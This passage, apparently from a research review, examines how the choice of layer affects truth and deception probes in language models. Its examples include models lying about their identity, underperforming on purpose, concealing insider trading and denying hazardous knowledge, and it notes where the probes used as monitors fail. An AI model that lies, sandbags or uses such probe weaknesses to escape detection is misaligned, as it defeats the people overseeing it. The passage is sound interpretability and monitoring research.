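Early layers can mislead too. Marks and Tegmark's plots had already shown that in early layers, the direction from false to true city statements is reversed when the statements are negated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the effect on probes trained on affirmative statements at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4, but at layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, which means they scored nearly all false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. AUROC on negated statements recovered in the middle layers.

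The formula for truth and answer components also applies here, where $a$ is now a component that changes sign when the sentence contains "not". At layer 7, this component explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, and the general truth component explained about 0.10. If these shares represent squared lengths, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences was roughly −0.6. At layer 12, each component explained about 0.33, so under the same assumption the directions were perpendicular. The general component dominated in later layers.

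In an earlier study, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler analysed layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this describes a stage of the model's processing rather than a general property of truth. If they are right, the choice of layer affected a conclusion about how models represent truth, not just a probe's score.

The two reversals make it hard to find a layer where a probe trained on honest, affirmative statements is reliable. In Llama-3.1-8B, such a probe fails on negations in the early layers and probably fails on lies in the late ones. The middle layers are a reasonable compromise, and Mallen and colleagues' probes usually still tracked the truth there in models trained to make errors. But the honest and lying directions start to diverge at layer 9, while the probe still has trouble with negations, so there may be few layers where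 it handles both negations and lies. Training on negated statements and examples of lying addresses the cause more directly than choosing a layer does.

### Deception probes at different depths

A deception probe is meant to detect lying, rather than whether a statement is true. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained such probes at each layer of six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, including two versions tuned for reasoning. The models wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions, and the probes classified each argument as one kind or the other. Accuracy was near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then declined slightly.

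Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether that depth works for other lies. They compared probes at 20% and 66% of the depth of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, choosing 66% because of the peak Boxo and colleagues found. They trained the probes on one dataset of lies and tested them on four others containing very different lies. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression probes.

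| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.46 |

On hazardous multiple-choice questions, the shallower probe is weak but useful. The deeper probe would rank an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie 69% of the time, which makes it worse than useless as a monitor. Testing only on the first kind of lie would have favoured the deeper layer.

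Changing the layer does not help with the last kind of lie, because the probes rank it backwards at both depths. The training data is the more likely cause, as it contained ordinary falsehoods but no denials of dangerous knowledge. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so a difference as small as 0.08 could be noise.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that layer choice matters little. It builds on a probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), trained on identical factual statements under an honest and a dishonest system prompt. The original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 variants on Gemma-2-9B and calculated how much of the variation in the variants' scores came from each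 design choice. The pair of system prompts accounted for 70.6% and the layer for 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

The training prompts clearly deserve more attention than the layer, but the choice of layer can still matter, even though it accounts for only 2.7% of the variation. That share depends on the range of layers tested. On Gemma-2-9B, the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, or 48% to 74% of the depth, which leaves out the early and late layers where truth probes reverse. Opposite effects can also cancel in an average. Depth changes the average AUROC over Moustafa and colleagues' four test sets by only 0.025, but it changes the AUROC on one of those sets by 0.33.

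### What a result at one layer can show

A probe that scores at chance shows only that one kind of classifier, trained on certain data, failed to detect the concept at one layer and token position. The concept may still be present in the model.

A probe can miss information at an early layer because the model may not have computed it yet. In another version of Jayabahu's game, the prompt gave the sizes of two queues and a rule for comparing them instead of stating the bit. On Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both allies and rivals was at chance through layer 16, then reached 1.000. A researcher who probed only layer 16, at 38% of the depth, would have missed the bit. Poulis and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic. Their probes for whether a one-step sum was correct scored only about 0.65 at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, but separated correct and incorrect sums well by layer 25.

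The concept may also lie along a different direction from the probe's, as it does at the middle layer of the illustration. Or the layer may contain the information in a form that no linear probe can read. For example, if a layer contained only the answer the model should give and whether the user is a rival, those two facts would together determine the secret bit. But if all combinations of the two were equally common, a linear probe for the secret bit would do no better than chance, as Leung's probe for negated adjectives did at the embedding.

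A null result is more convincing if the same probe detects the concept in cases where the researcher knows it is present. Even then, the result applies only to the layers and directions tested.

Conversely, a probe can score high even if the model doesn't use what the probe reads. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had been instructed to deceive rivals, using two probe directions at layer 32. The direction trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected truth better than the ally-trained direction, but steering with it had less effect on the model's answers. On trials where the bit was 1, it moved the share of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 0.16 and 0.93.

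Neither result proves that the model uses a representation of truth. Jayabahu steered the model in the same way on every trial, which could have biased it towards answering "1". Being able to read a concept from a layer also doesn't show that the concept drives behaviour, so that claim needs its own experiment.

### A check for claims about what a model represents

Someone judging a claim such as "the model knew it was lying" or "the model doesn't represent this harm" can ask for six things.

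- The researchers fixed the rule for choosing layers before they saw the result. Otherwise they could have picked the layer that gave the answer they expected, and selection optimism would inflate its score.
- They show the score at every layer, including layers where the probe fails. A curve that crosses 0.5 is a warning that the conclusion depends on depth.
- They keep the signs of their directions and scores. Taking absolute cosines, or counting an AUROC of 0.01 as 0.99, hides a reversal.
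- They test the probe on shifted data in which the concept and its likely substitutes disagree. For truth, this means negated statements and lies as well as new topics.
- The conclusion holds across several layers that pass the same quality tests. If it doesn't, the researchers report the disagreement. Averaging can hide it, and a monitor that combines layers of opposite sign may cancel its own signal.
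- If the claim is about what causes a behaviour, they intervene and include controls. If it is only about what a probe can read, they don't need to.

Passing this check would rule out the errors in the cases above that come from looking at one convenient layer. It would not prove a claim true, because the same fault in the training data could affect every layer.

### A worked model: the motive study

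*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) shows how to set such rules in practice. In its scenario, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague, Dr Schmitt, is billing an insurer for services he never provided. In most versions, Dr Bauer reports him. Language models rate Dr Bauer as less eager to harm Dr Schmitt than human readers do. Wu and Shi asked whether Gemma 4 12B represents this malicious motive but leaves it out of its rating, or represents little of it to begin with.

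They trained probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They scaled the probe's output so that texts stating the malicious motive averaged 1 and texts stating its opposite, duty, averaged 0. Then they examined every third layer from layer 6 and admitted a layer only if it met these conditions:

- The probe had an AUROC of at least 0.8 on events left out of training.
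- An irrelevant sentence, "Dr Bauer did this on a Tuesday afternoon", changed the average reading by less than 0.2 in every version of the scenario.
- For the malicious motive, a sentence denying it ("although he did not want to harm Dr Schmitt") gave a reading below 0.5.

The second and third conditions catch problems that an accuracy score misses. The following numbers are invented to show how.

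| Layer | 12 | 21 | 30 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on unseen events | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Change after an irrelevant sentence | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Reading when the text denies the motive | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Reading of the original scenario | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Admitted | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The probe at layer 21 has the highest AUROC, but it also responds to text that denies a malicious motive, so it is probably detecting words such as "harm". Its reading of 0.62 would suggest that the model detects malice without reporting it. The two admitted layers average 0.14, which supports the opposite conclusion.

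In the actual study, the layers examined between 27 and 45 passed the test for malice. Wu and Shi chose these layers in a pilot, registered them before the main run, and averaged over all of them. The same layers passed again with new simulated respondents. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the clinic, the internal reading of malice was 0.10 and the model's own rating, on the same scale, was −0.02. When he went to the authorities, the figures were 0.16 and 0.01. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

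The null result is credible for malice because the probe responded when a malicious motive was present. Stating the motive outright raised the reading to between 0.90 and 1.01. Giving Dr Bauer a grudge without stating a motive raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

The evidence for a second motive, self-interest, is weaker. Adding a rivalry over a job raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03, so this probe may miss self-interest that the text only implies. The study also uses a lenient rule that counts any interval including zero as support for "no difference", although the intervals for self-interest are also consistent with the model understating the motive by about 0.2. Wu and Shi say that a reading near zero means there is no linear signal along the probe's direction, but does not rule out other relevant information.

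They tested causation separately by pushing the activations along the malice probe's weights. This barely changed the ratings until the push was strong enough to stop the model from answering with a number. At layer 33, they instead added 0.88 times the difference in mean activations between texts stating malice and texts stating duty, which raised the malice rating to the human level. The ratings therefore respond to that direction, but it isn't specific to malice. The same push brought the self-interest rating to within 0.06 points of the human rating and increased the model's overestimate of concern for others from 0.53 to 0.78 points.
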